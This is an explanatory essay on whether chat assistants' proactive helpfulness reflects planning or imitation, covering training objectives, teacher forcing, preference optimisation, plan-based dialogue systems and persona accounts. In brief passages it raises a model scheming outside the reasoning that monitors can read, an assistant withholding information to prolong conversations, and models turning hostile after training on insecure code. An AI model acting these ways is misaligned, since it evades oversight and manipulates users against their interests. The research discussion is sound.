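# Whether proactive helpfulness in chat models reflects planning or imitation

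## What proactive helpfulness, planning and imitation mean

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, neural networks that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on all the text before it. Their answers often include more than the user asked for. For example, an assistant might add a note on storing leftovers when asked about a recipe, or mention the filing deadline when asked about a tax form. A person who adds such things has usually thought a step ahead. A language model may be doing something similar, but it could also write the same sentences without looking ahead, because its training text is full of people adding such notes and later training may have rewarded it for adding them too.

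The difference between planning and imitation affects how well proactive helpfulness should hold up in unfamiliar cases. A model that only repeats additions common in its training data will miss a need that the data never paired with a warning. The difference also matters for safety. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model whose planning never appears in its written reasoning could scheme without alerting whoever monitors that reasoning.

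### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user writes, "I'm repainting my bathroom this weekend. How long should I leave between coats of water-based paint?" An assistant could reply "About four hours" and stop there. It could also add "though paint dries more slowly in a damp room, so open the window," "and you can use the shower again a day after the last coat," or "Let me know if you need anything else!"

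The advice about the window is *volunteered context*, a fact, warning or condition that the assistant adds without being asked. The remark about the shower is an *anticipated follow-up*, an answer to a question the user would probably have asked next. Both are forms of *proactive helpfulness*, which means useful content that the user did not ask for but that serves a need the conversation implies. The cheerful ending is a *generic closing offer*. It does not count as proactive helpfulness because it uses no detail of the conversation and would fit equally well after an answer on an unrelated subject.

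*ProactBench*, a test of chat models by Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026), uses nearly the same criterion, under which a response is proactive if it addresses a need that the dialogue so far implies but doesn't state. In one example, a user has finished preparing an event and mentions loading the hatchback the next day. One reply wishes the user a safe drive, while the proactive one suggests packing the car in reverse order of installation, so that the things needed first come out first.

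Some endings fall between a generic offer and completed work. "Shall I work out how much paint two coats will take?" is specific, since it mentions the two coats and is based on a guess about the user's next step. But it gives the user less than an answer that already includes the quantity.

Proactive helpfulness is easy to confuse with asking clarifying questions and with following instructions. A clarifying question ("Is it a quick-drying emulsion?") may show a good grasp of what the answer depends on, but it gives the user no information, and the user has to respond before getting any benefit. Harfi and colleagues treat it as merely reactive when it asks for something the user has already supplied. Advice counts as instruction-following when the user asked for it. If the user had asked "How long between coats, and does it matter that it's a bathroom?", the advice about the window would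 have been the second half of the answer. Whether a sentence is proactive therefore depends on the conversation. If the user has already mentioned that the window is open, the advice is still unrequested but no longer useful.

### How an assistant is made

Everything an assistant volunteers has its roots in training, which usually runs through several stages. In *pretraining*, a developer takes a very large body of text and adjusts the network to predict each token from the tokens before it. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the adjustment lowers the loss

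$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that in fact came next. Nobody sets out to teach helpfulness at this stage. But the text includes forum threads, manuals and letters of advice, and a model that has to predict the replies under a question about bathroom paint does better if it expects somebody to bring up ventilation.

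In the next stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer trains the assistant to reproduce *demonstrations*, which are example answers that people or other models wrote or selected. The loss is usually the same next-token loss, now applied to these answers. If the writers tended to add a warning where one was needed, the assistant learns to do so too, but it also learns any of their habits that served no purpose.

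The developer then gathers *preference data*, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with a judgement of which is better. Developers often use these pairs to train a *reward model*, a separate model that gives a score $r(x, y)$ to answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A standard method for fitting it assumes that a judge prefers $y_a$ to $y_b$ with probability $\sigma(r(x, y_a) - r(x, y_b))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. In *reinforcement learning*, the assistant then writes whole answers, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the pairs. Developers also run reinforcement learning on tasks with results that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and models learn much of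 their habit of writing out long reasoning before they answer from this training.

In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model learns token by token from existing text. In reinforcement learning, it is scored on an answer it wrote itself, and a poor opening can make the rest of that answer worse.

### When a future word counts as a planned one

Much of the disagreement about planning in language models comes from using the word loosely. Hanna and Ameisen complain that earlier studies mostly looked inside models for signs of a goal and did not check for any reasoning towards it. They say a model does *latent planning*, meaning planning that it does not write out, when it holds an internal representation of some future word or idea and that representation serves two functions.

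*Forward planning* means that the representation causes the model to produce that word or idea at some point beyond the next token. *Backward planning* means that the representation also shapes the text in between so that the later word fits. Both conditions are causal, so it is not enough that an observer could predict the later word from the model's internals.

Their example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin." By the time a model has processed "Texas", it may already represent Austin. If deleting this representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two words later, the forward condition is met. But the model can predict "is", the word in between, without representing which city is the capital. If the representation of Austin has no effect on that prediction, the model has retrieved a fact early but, on this definition, has not planned.

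Being able to predict a model's future word is even weaker evidence that the model planned it. Researchers usually make such predictions with a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to read some property from a model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each token. Hanna and Ameisen give the examples of a model that always outputs the same token and one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could probably predict many of either model's future tokens, though neither task requires planning. They add that probes are known to pick up information that the model never uses. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to intervene in its computation. One method is *activation patching*, in which they replace a hidden state with one from a run on a different text and see whether the output changes.

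The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" could meet both conditions. The choice of "an" over "a" depends on a noun that the model has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen used such sentences in their simplest experiments, which they ran on open models from the Qwen-3 family. They did not test advice in chat answers.

Applying the definition of latent planning to chat answers takes some care, because most volunteered context needs no preparation in the earlier text. Suppose the assistant begins "About four hours in a dry room" and goes on to the advice about the window. This would be latent planning in the strict sense if a representation of the coming advice caused both the advice and the words "in a dry room", which prepare for it. But "About four hours" could come before a remark about windows, a remark about showers, or a full stop. When context is simply added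 at the end, backward planning has very little earlier text to shape, so failing to find it there would be weak evidence that the model lacks the capacity. It would still leave no grounds for saying that the particular addition was planned in the strict sense.

### Four explanations of a proactive sentence

Say that the assistant did add the advice about the window. At least four different processes could have put it there.

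The advice may be a *fixed phrase*. Training can make a phrase so probable at a certain point in an answer that the model produces it whatever the conversation is about. Generic closing offers are likely examples, and a stock line such as "always follow the manufacturer's instructions" might be another.

The added sentence may come from a *learned association* between kinds of question and kinds of addition. Questions about paint go with advice on ventilation, much as questions about medicines go with advice to see a doctor. On this account, the model doesn't use the fact that the room is a bathroom, and it would give the same sentence to somebody painting a bedroom.

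Or the model may have *inferred a need*. From the word "bathroom", it infers that the room is damp, that damp air slows drying, and that the user would want to know this. It makes this inference while answering, and could do so for combinations that no demonstration contained. But none of the inference is about the text it will write later. After the model writes "About four hours", another sentence could follow, and advice about airing the room is likely because the model has represented the room as damp since reading the question.

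The remaining possibility is a *plan*, in which the model chooses the advice before reaching that point in the answer and writes towards it. The plan may be latent, or it may be written out, since many current models produce reasoning before the answer. That reasoning may contain a line such as "mention the damp, then say when the shower is usable". Written reasoning is easier to study, but it may not be what produced the answer.

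Fixed phrases and learned associations are both *imitation*. The model produces proactive content because similar content followed similar prompts in training, and it doesn't represent or use any future element. An inferred need is harder to classify, because it also involves no future element but goes beyond repeating what usually follows a certain type of prompt. A choice between only planning and imitation leaves it out, though it may well explain many good additions.

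*Amortised planning* means that training has stored the results of planning in the model's weights, so the model does not work out a plan when it answers. A careful person may have thought hard about the problems bathroom painters run into, then written a demonstration that mentions the window. Or reinforcement learning may have tried thousands of answers and strengthened those that left users with no further problem. In either case the looking ahead happened earlier, and the model could be relying only on an association when it answers.

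The explanations lead to different expectations when a researcher changes something:

| Explanation | Reword the question, keep its meaning | Remove the detail that creates the need ("bathroom" becomes "bedroom") | Intervene on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | The addition stays, almost word for word | The addition stays | Altering the representation of the user's situation has no effect on it |
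| Learned association | The addition stays while the question still resembles its usual type, and may vanish under unusual wording | The addition stays, since the type of question is the same | Altering the representation of the question's type changes the addition; altering the representation of the detail does not |
| Inferred need | The addition stays in substance | The addition vanishes, or changes to suit the new situation | Patching in the state for "bedroom" removes it; no separate representation of the coming advice exists to be altered |
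| Planning, latent or written out | The addition stays in substance | The addition vanishes, or changes to suit the new situation | Suppressing the representation of the coming advice removes the advice and also changes the text leading to it; for a written plan, editing the reasoning changes the answer |

The rows for an inferred need and for planning match on both changes to the question, so experiments that only vary the prompt can show that a model is sensitive to the user's situation but not that it planned. To show planning, a researcher has to study the model's internals or, where the plan is written out, alter the reasoning.

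The line between a learned association and an inferred need is also less firm than it looks in the table. "Painting a bathroom" could be a type of question with its own usual additions, and a large model can store a great many types. More unusual details make the test more informative. If the user mentions a parrot in the next room and the assistant warns that fumes can harm birds, an inference is more plausible, but still not certain, because bird keepers write about fumes too and their posts may well be in the training data. More than one explanation can also apply to the same answer, which can contain an inferred warning and end with a fixed phrase.

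Testing for planning by intervening on a model's representations is also difficult. Hanna and Ameisen found that the representations that drove planning in their models seemed simply to stand for the planned word, and they were not specific to planning. Such a representation can be identified as a plan only by its effects. In a chat answer, researchers would have to distinguish the model's representation of "the room is damp" as a fact about the user from its representation of the same phrase as something it is about to write, and the two may be mostly the same.

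When a model answers a follow-up question before the user asks it, *user-turn generation* can test whether the model is able to predict that question. The researcher has the assistant model write the user's next message in response to its own answer. A model that predicts the user's reaction well has the information it needs to plan around that reaction, but it may not use that information when it answers.

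### A railway clerk that plans

A worked example of volunteering information by real planning long predates chat models. In the late 1970s, researchers centred on the University of Toronto described conversation in terms borrowed from planning programs, and one of them, James Allen, built a program that played the clerk at a railway information booth. *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (Perrault, Allen and Cohen, 1978) gives an exchange in which a passenger asks when the next train to Montreal leaves and the clerk answers "At 6:15 at Gate 7," though the passenger had not asked about the gate.

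In this work, a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state of the world to a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards. Speaking is also an action. For example, to inform somebody of something, the speaker must believe it, and the effect is that the hearer believes that the speaker believes it. A hearer who knows which actions lead to which effects can work backwards from what somebody said to the plan behind it, which is usually called *plan recognition*.

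Allen and Perrault's *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* (1979) gives the example of a traveller who asks a clerk, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" The clerk first interprets this literally as a yes-or-no question, so the traveller's apparent goal is to find out whether the clerk knows the time. The clerk then uses rules of plausible inference to extend this goal into a plan. Someone who wants to know whether something is true may well want it to be true, so the traveller wants the clerk to know the time. Knowing the time is a precondition for telling it, so the traveller wants the clerk to tell it. Someone who wants an action plausibly wants its effects, so the traveller wants to know when the train leaves.

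The clerk next searches the reconstructed plan for *obstacles*, which are goals that the speaker cannot easily achieve without help. The traveller has two such goals, to find out whether the clerk knows the time and to find out the time itself. The reply "Yes, at 3:15" meets both.

These inferences are uncertain and many chains of them are possible, so the model needs ways to rate them. One rule of thumb gives a lower rating to any interpretation in which the speaker is trying to bring about something they already believe is true. Expectations about the setting also help. Perrault and colleagues have the clerk assume that passengers want either to board departing trains or to meet arriving ones, which is enough for the clerk to understand even a fragment like "The 3:15 train to Windsor?"

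The clerk can arrive at the answer to the Montreal passenger by inferring from the question what the passenger plans to do. Someone who asks for a departure time probably means to board the train, which requires being in the right place at the right time. If the clerk has no reason to think that the passenger knows the gate, the missing gate is an obstacle. The clerk must also want to help the passenger overcome it. In *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), Perrault and Allen describe the core of helpfulness as adopting another agent's goal and then trying to achieve it. They mention a shop assistant who, on hearing "Where are the steaks?", replies "How many do you want?" The assistant has inferred that the customer wants steaks and decided to fetch them.

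The same search for obstacles can lead a helper to replace the requested answer altogether. If a driver asks where the nearest service station is and it is shut, the helpful reply is "It's closed", because "Two blocks east" would be accurate but misleading.

The gate example comes from the theory's illustrations, not from the program's output. Perrault and Allen say the program took in simple English sentences and output the speech acts it recognised, along with their content. It was limited to short exchanges and a few goals that a traveller could have.

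Still, the theory makes clear, as the bathroom example did not, that whether an answer is proactive depends on what the user meant to ask for. Allen and Perrault describe two ways the clerk might come to answer "Yes, at 3:15". The traveller may have wanted only a yes or no, as a parent might when leaving a child at the station, and the clerk added the time to be helpful. Or the traveller may have meant the clerk to infer that they wanted the time, which would make the question an indirect request for it. The clerk volunteered the time only in the first case. A clerk who cannot give the time owes the traveller an explanation only in the second. With a real user, it is often unclear which kind of question was meant.

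Perrault and colleagues also describe OSCAR, a program that planned its own utterances, and it comes closer to planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. It worked backwards from a goal, choosing actions with the desired effects and then checking what those actions required. Suppose OSCAR is outside a closed room and wants the user, who is inside, to open the door. Opening the door takes a key. If OSCAR believes that the user does not know where the key is, it can plan to say "Please open the door. The key is in the closet." The sentence about the key is there because of a later event, the opening of the door, that the program represents explicitly. (OSCAR is pursuing its own goal here, so this is planning without the generosity.)

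The additions also change when the other person's plan changes. Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, imagines a robot that hears "Do you have a watch?" The right reply gives the time if the speaker has just glanced at a bare wrist, and the make if the speaker is arguing with a friend about which watches robots wear. "Yes" is enough if the speaker needs a watch as a part for an improvised escape device. Blaylock also mentions WIZARD, a help system from 1983 that monitored people's computer use and offered a hint when it recognised an inefficient plan, such as copying a file and deleting the original instead of renaming it.

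A clerk could also say "At 6:15 at Gate 7" because the booth has a rule that every departure time comes with a gate. This clerk and one who plans would usually give the same answers, but they would differ if a passenger said, "I'm standing at Gate 7, when does the Montreal train leave?" The planning clerk would see that the passenger lacks only the time and give just that, while the clerk following the rule would repeat the gate. A researcher can test a program like Allen's more directly by deleting the expectation that passengers board trains and checking whether the program still infers that the passenger needs the gate. A chat model has no written list of expectations, so the researcher would first have to find whatever does the same job among its hidden states.

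## What each training objective can teach about looking ahead

If a chat model has anything like the railway clerk's expectations about passengers, it acquired them in training, since nobody writes in a rule that people who paint bathrooms need a warning about damp. Training works by scoring text, and none of the usual scores depends on how the model produced that text. Two models that assign the same probability to every possible answer get the same loss and the same reward, even if one works out a plan before it writes and the other never does. The mathematics of an objective therefore can't show that a model plans, but it can show whether planning would improve the score and whether a method that needs less computation would do as well.

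### Predicting people who plan

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer adjusts the model to lower

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right].$$

Here $D$ is the collection of demonstrations, $x$ is a prompt, and $y$ is the demonstrated answer, which has $|y|$ tokens. The answer's $i$-th token is $y_i$, and all the answer tokens before it are $y_{<i}$. The model's weights are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over demonstrations. Apart from the division into prompt and answer, this loss is the same as the pretraining loss given earlier.

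Predicting one token at a time does not rule out planning. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it (the chain rule of probability). So for any process that produces text, some next-token predictor gives every text exactly the same probability as that process does. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the most tempting defence of the method. A large enough network could represent such a predictor, but training may not find it.

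A more ambitious argument is that good prediction requires a model to represent plans. People usually know roughly what they will say before they write it, so a reader who can infer their plan should predict their next paragraph better than one who only knows which words tend to follow which. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a short story that a purely pretrained version of Claude helped to write. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. According to the paper, the model has to represent what both characters believe and want, and what the story's implied author intends, to continue such a story.

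The argument is more convincing for inferred needs than for plans. David's motives are already in the text, and working out what he will do resembles what Allen's clerk did with the traveller. Latent planning requires more, since the model has to represent its own later text and fit the earlier words to it. The story's author may have done that. If so, a model that predicts the author well would need some estimate of where the story is going, but a vague estimate may be good enough. After "About four hours", an answer can continue in thousands of ways, and the model lowers its loss by assigning good probabilities to the next token. Working out a few complete continuations would hardly improve those probabilities. It would help more when only a few continuations are possible, as when a line of verse must rhyme, but advice on paint is rarely that constrained.

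The network's structure does favour preparation, because it uses the hidden states at earlier tokens to predict later ones. The loss on a later token therefore also adjusts what the network computes at earlier tokens. For example, training can strengthen a computation at the word "bathroom" that only becomes useful twenty tokens later. Wu and colleagues call this effect pre-caching.

### How teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan

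The $y_{<i}$ in the supervised loss are the demonstrator's words, so during this training the model never continues text it wrote itself. Researchers call this *teacher forcing*. Bachmann and Nagarajan separate its effects from a more familiar complaint, that small errors add up as a model writes. If each token had a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer would contain an error more than 85% of the time. They reply that such a model may still have learned a good plan and only made mistakes carrying it out, so a program that checks and backtracks could recover the plan. They are more worried that teacher forcing may never teach the model the plan.

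To show this, they built a task around a *path-star* graph, in which several separate paths run outwards from a central node like spokes. The model reads a shuffled list of all the connections and the names of the centre and the goal, which is at the end of one spoke. It must then write out the nodes from the centre to the goal. The only real decision is the first step, which the model can work out by tracing the path back from the goal to the centre. After that, it only has to follow the spoke.

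Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct first node when it learns to predict the second. It can look up what the first node connects to and continue this way to the end without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned to predict the later nodes with this cheat, only the first node can still train it to trace the path back from the goal. Training on that node gives almost no partial credit, because one wrong step in the tracing makes the answer wrong. If the model has to find the right operation among $c$ candidates for each of $l$ steps, there are $c^l$ possible combinations.

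The experimenters trained small transformers, GPT-2 large and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with $d$ spokes, the models found the right path about $1/d$ of the time, as often as random guessing would. When given a random first step, they followed that spoke to its end almost every time, except on graphs with many spokes, where training was difficult. The same kinds of network could solve the task when they learned to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre. Hiding the correct earlier nodes during training made the task too hard in most cases, but on some easier graphs, models trained this way learned to choose the right first step. They learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

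Something similar could happen with advice. Suppose a demonstration reads, "About four hours in a dry room, but a bathroom stays damp, so open the window." The demonstrator wrote "in a dry room" because the warning was coming. Those words come before the warning, so the model can easily predict the warning from them. It can learn to predict "in a dry room" itself from how often such phrases appear in answers about bathrooms. By learning both patterns, the model could write an answer that looks planned.

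The comparison is loose, because only tracing the whole path helps with the first step on a path-star graph, whereas the word "bathroom" alone is a good clue that a remark about damp will follow. A model could learn that link without any search. Bachmann and Nagarajan extend their argument to novels, conjecturing that teacher-forced models will introduce arbitrary conflicts and then resolve them in contrived ways, but they acknowledge that this is hard to test.

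Hanna and Ameisen apply the argument to their example, "an accountant". If a model fails to predict "an" during training, the text supplies it anyway, and the model can learn to predict "accountant" from there. They suspect that models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to lower the loss. Even so, the largest Qwen-3 model whose internals they traced used a representation of the coming noun to choose the article. Teacher forcing evidently did not prevent planning over that short distance, although the model had also been through later stages of training.

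*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) works out what a model learns in a simple case when it fits the supervised loss as well as possible. The paper treats planning as finding a path through a graph. In one version, each node is an arrangement of coloured blocks and each connection is a permitted move. The paper assumes that the model's choice of next node depends only on the current node and the target, and proves that the best-fitting model then reproduces the frequencies in its training data. If node $k$ came next in 30% of the training examples with a given current node and target, the model chooses $k$ 30% of the time. If that pair never occurred in training, the loss does not constrain the choice.

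In the same way, if 30 of 100 demonstrations about painting bathrooms mention the window, the model that best fits them mentions it 30% of the time. The theorem does not cover how a model generalizes to new prompts, such as one from a user who also keeps a parrot in the next room. A large chat model would carry something over from similar prompts, but Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on a single-layer transformer.

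Some researchers try to build looking ahead into the model or its training. For example, *Thinking into the Future* (2026) proposes latent lookahead training, and *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes models that can consult possible continuations before choosing a token. These models did better than larger ordinary transformers on several tasks, but for some tasks the gain may have come from the extra computation rather than from information in the continuations.

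### Rewarding the answers that raters prefer

Preference training scores whole answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual mathematics. It begins with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns rewards into the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

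The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so this is the same rule as the one with $\sigma$ given earlier. Reinforcement learning then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the starting model's, and is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the drift counts against the reward. The best possible model for this objective is

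$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the optimum takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward.

To see how this affects volunteered context, suppose raters prefer the answer with the advice about the window to the plain "About four hours" 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of 80 to 20 equal $e$ raised to the reward gap, so the gap is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Suppose also that the starting model gives the advice 10% of the time, and that every answer with the advice gets the same reward. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the weight of those answers by 4, and the new rate is $0.4/(0.4+0.9)$, or about 31%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier is $4^2 = 16$ and the rate is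 $1.6/(1.6+0.9) = 64\%$.

The assistant has become much more forthcoming, but the calculation uses only the starting rate, the raters' preference and the strength of the penalty, none of which represents a plan. A model that attaches advice on ventilation to every question about paint would score the same on this prompt as one that gives the advice because it predicts damp.

The reward model may also be unable to tell useful additions from empty ones. Suppose the starting model adds grounded advice in 10% of its answers and a generic closing offer in another 10%, and leaves the remaining 80% plain. The raters themselves like only the grounded advice and are indifferent between a generic offer and no addition. A reward model that has merely learned "longer and friendlier is better" would give both additions the same bonus of $\ln 4$. The optimum then depends on which reward model the developer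 uses:

| Kind of answer | Starting model | Additions confused, $\beta=1$ | Additions confused, $\beta=0.5$ | Additions told apart, $\beta=1$ | Additions told apart, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded advice | 10% | 25% | 40% | 31% | 64% |
| Generic offer | 10% | 25% | 40% | 8% | 4% |
| No addition | 80% | 50% | 20% | 62% | 32% |

If the reward model can't distinguish grounded advice from generic offers, both become four times as common at the weaker penalty. Optimizing harder for the same reward would never change the ratio between them, but a developer might mistake the increase in grounded advice for growing foresight.

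The optimum also depends heavily on where the model starts. If the starting model gave the advice only once in 1,000 answers, the same preference at $\beta = 0.5$ would raise that to about 1.6%, and an answer with zero probability would stay at zero. In practice, reinforcement learning can also strengthen only the answers that the model happens to write. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that behaviours with negligible starting probability are hard to discover and reinforce, but that a sufficiently dense and correct reward can teach them. A dense reward gives feedback at many points along the way. Ordinary preference training judges only the finished answer, so it probably relies a good deal on kinds of advice that the model already gives occasionally.

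### Learning from one's own openings

Hanna and Ameisen hypothesize, but did not test, that reinforcement learning could increase the pressure to plan when the model learns from answers it has just written itself (*on-policy* training). The model then has to continue from its own opening, even a bad one, whereas in teacher forcing it always continues from the demonstrator's words. If it begins with a flat "You can recoat after four hours" and then adds that in a bathroom it could take eight, the answer contradicts itself and a rater may mark it down. The update then makes that opening less likely.

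A model could avoid the contradiction by representing the warning before it begins to write. It could also learn to open answers about damp rooms with a qualified time, because answers that began this way scored better. The second case is amortised planning, and it is the main reason a reward for foresight need not produce a model that plans. People do much the same when they memorise chess openings that somebody else worked out move by move.

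Training can also store planning done by another model. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* mentions that one could train an ordinary token-by-token model to imitate the choices of a model that judges whole texts, and describes this as "compiling system 2 into system 1". In psychology, system 2 is slow, deliberate thinking and system 1 is fast, automatic thinking.

Wang and colleagues give another reason not to expect too much from on-policy training. In their graph setting, the simplest form of reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. They prove that its loss is the same as that of supervised training on the model's own correct paths, so the objective contains no extra term for planning. Reinforcement learning did better in their experiments mainly because the model kept generating paths that the original data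 lacked and learned from the correct ones. Its paths also became less varied as training went on, even after it had solved every training problem. Adding a KL penalty preserved some variety but lowered accuracy.

Their theorem suggests that on-policy training would not automatically remove the Clever Hans cheat either. In the model's own correct paths, each later node still follows easily from the one before, and the model still has to get the first node right in one step. This inference combines two papers that used different graphs, but it makes Hanna and Ameisen's hypothesis less certain.

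The method of preference training also matters. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same optimum $\pi^*$ but skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The developer collects pairs of answers once, then raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The model therefore learns from finished texts again, with the earlier words supplied. If Hanna and Ameisen are right, two assistants trained on the same preferences could volunteer advice equally often, even though only the one trained on-policy had faced much pressure to plan.

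### Rewarding an answer or a whole conversation

The reward $r(x,y)$ covers one answer to one prompt, but it can still teach a model to anticipate follow-ups, even if the developer doesn't reward the whole conversation. A rater who reads a single answer can imagine what would happen next. She may prefer the answer that mentions the shower because she expects the user to want one soon. Her choice then contains a prediction about the next turn, and a reward model that learns to reproduce such choices will favour answers that fit the prediction, although it is never given the next turn.

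The rater can only pass on a guess about what users would have asked. Suppose reading the sentence about the shower takes every user 0.2 units of effort and saves one unit for each user who would otherwise have had to ask. Including it saves an average of 0.4 units per user if 60% would have asked, but adds 0.1 units if only 10% would have. The rater has to estimate that percentage from her own experience, and nobody tells her when she gets it wrong. She may also favour the longer answer because it looks thorough.

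A reward can also score the whole conversation, $R(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_n, y_n)$, where each $x_i$ is a user message and each $y_i$ is the assistant's reply. The percentage can then come from what users actually do. If conversations go better when the first answer mentions the shower, that answer gets credit. Training with this reward requires users who reply, or a good simulation of them. CollabLLM, for example, scores an answer by simulating how the conversation might continue.

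The result depends on how the conversation is scored. A score that falls with every extra message the user has to write favours answering the shower question in advance, whereas one that rises with the length of the conversation favours holding the information back and ending with "Would you like to know when you can use the shower?" The second score could produce an assistant that foresees the user's needs very well and uses this to prolong the conversation. Both scores depend on later turns, but a model trained on either could still rely on a stored association between questions about bathrooms and questions about showers.

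### The assistant as a character

Some researchers describe an assistant as a character whose lines the model predicts, rather than as a model that plans its advice or has learned which advice goes with which question. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a dialogue agent to an improvising actor. In their account, the agent keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation goes on.

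Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks the agent to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The agent's answers are consistent with each other, but if the user gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply, the agent sometimes names a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. From this they conclude that the agent never chose an object. They add that an agent with a hidden monologue could write an object down at the start. Many current assistants do reason in writing before they answer. Their discussion also concerns models before any reinforcement learning.

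The same test would work on advice. A researcher could stop an answer after "About four hours in a dry room" and have the model finish it many times. If some endings recommend opening the window, others recommend a heater and others add nothing, the advice to open the window was not yet fixed when the model wrote "dry". The model could still have been likely to mention damp in some way, so varied endings are stronger evidence against a specific plan than against a general one.

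Marks and colleagues develop the idea for assistants that have been through the later stages of training. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They predict the effect of training on an answer by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. They use this to explain why models that learn to write insecure code also start to express hostility towards people, and why the effect disappears if the prompts ask for insecure code. Somebody who slips flaws into code unasked is probably malicious, but adding them on request is following instructions.

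For proactive helpfulness, this predicts that training on thoughtful, unrequested advice about paint will make the assistant more attentive to users with tax forms. The effect should be weaker if the prompts in the training examples asked for extra advice, because giving it would then show only obedience. A model that had only learned which additions go with which questions should become little more attentive to those users in either case. The evidence Marks and colleagues collect includes no test of volunteered advice.

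On the character view, imitation also involves more than repeating a considerate person's sentences, since playing the part well may require the model to infer what the user needs. But the model might represent only that the Assistant is a character who thinks ahead. That representation would make every kind of anticipatory remark more likely without specifying any particular one, so it would not be a plan by Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

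Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. Networks have learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples and therefore no characters to draw on, so goal-directed behaviour can have another source. They expect more reinforcement learning to give behaviour of this kind more opportunity to develop, though they had not noticed their account's predictions getting worse during 2025. They also imagine an assistant that learns to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if no character had that aim.

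One of their experiments matters for user-turn generation, where the assistant model predicts what a user will write. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, a probability puzzle that the model favours and a request for help poisoning a water supply. When the model continued the message, the coin landed on the puzzle 88% of the time and on the poisoning request 1% of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, the pretrained version of the model typically split about evenly between the two results. An assistant model's prediction of the user's next message may therefore partly reflect what the Assistant would prefer the user to write.

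## What demonstrations and preference data contain

A learned association can explain the advice about the window only if the model's training material pairs painting with ventilation often enough. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have not released the demonstrations they used, so nobody outside those companies can count how often the pairing appears in them. Outsiders can instead study the rules that developers publish for their assistants, datasets that researchers have built, and public collections of human judgements.

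### Written rules for volunteering

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the first draft, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it intended researchers and data labellers to use the text as a guide when creating data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of preference training described earlier. It had not yet used the draft this way, though it had based parts of it on guidance from earlier RLHF work. One default listed in *Introducing the Model Spec* is "Be as helpful as possible without overstepping", which leaves the labeller to decide how much unrequested advice is too much.

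The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives more detail. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates in December 2025 and August 2026. The August update revised the guidance on questions with false premises, which probably affects when an assistant should volunteer a correction.

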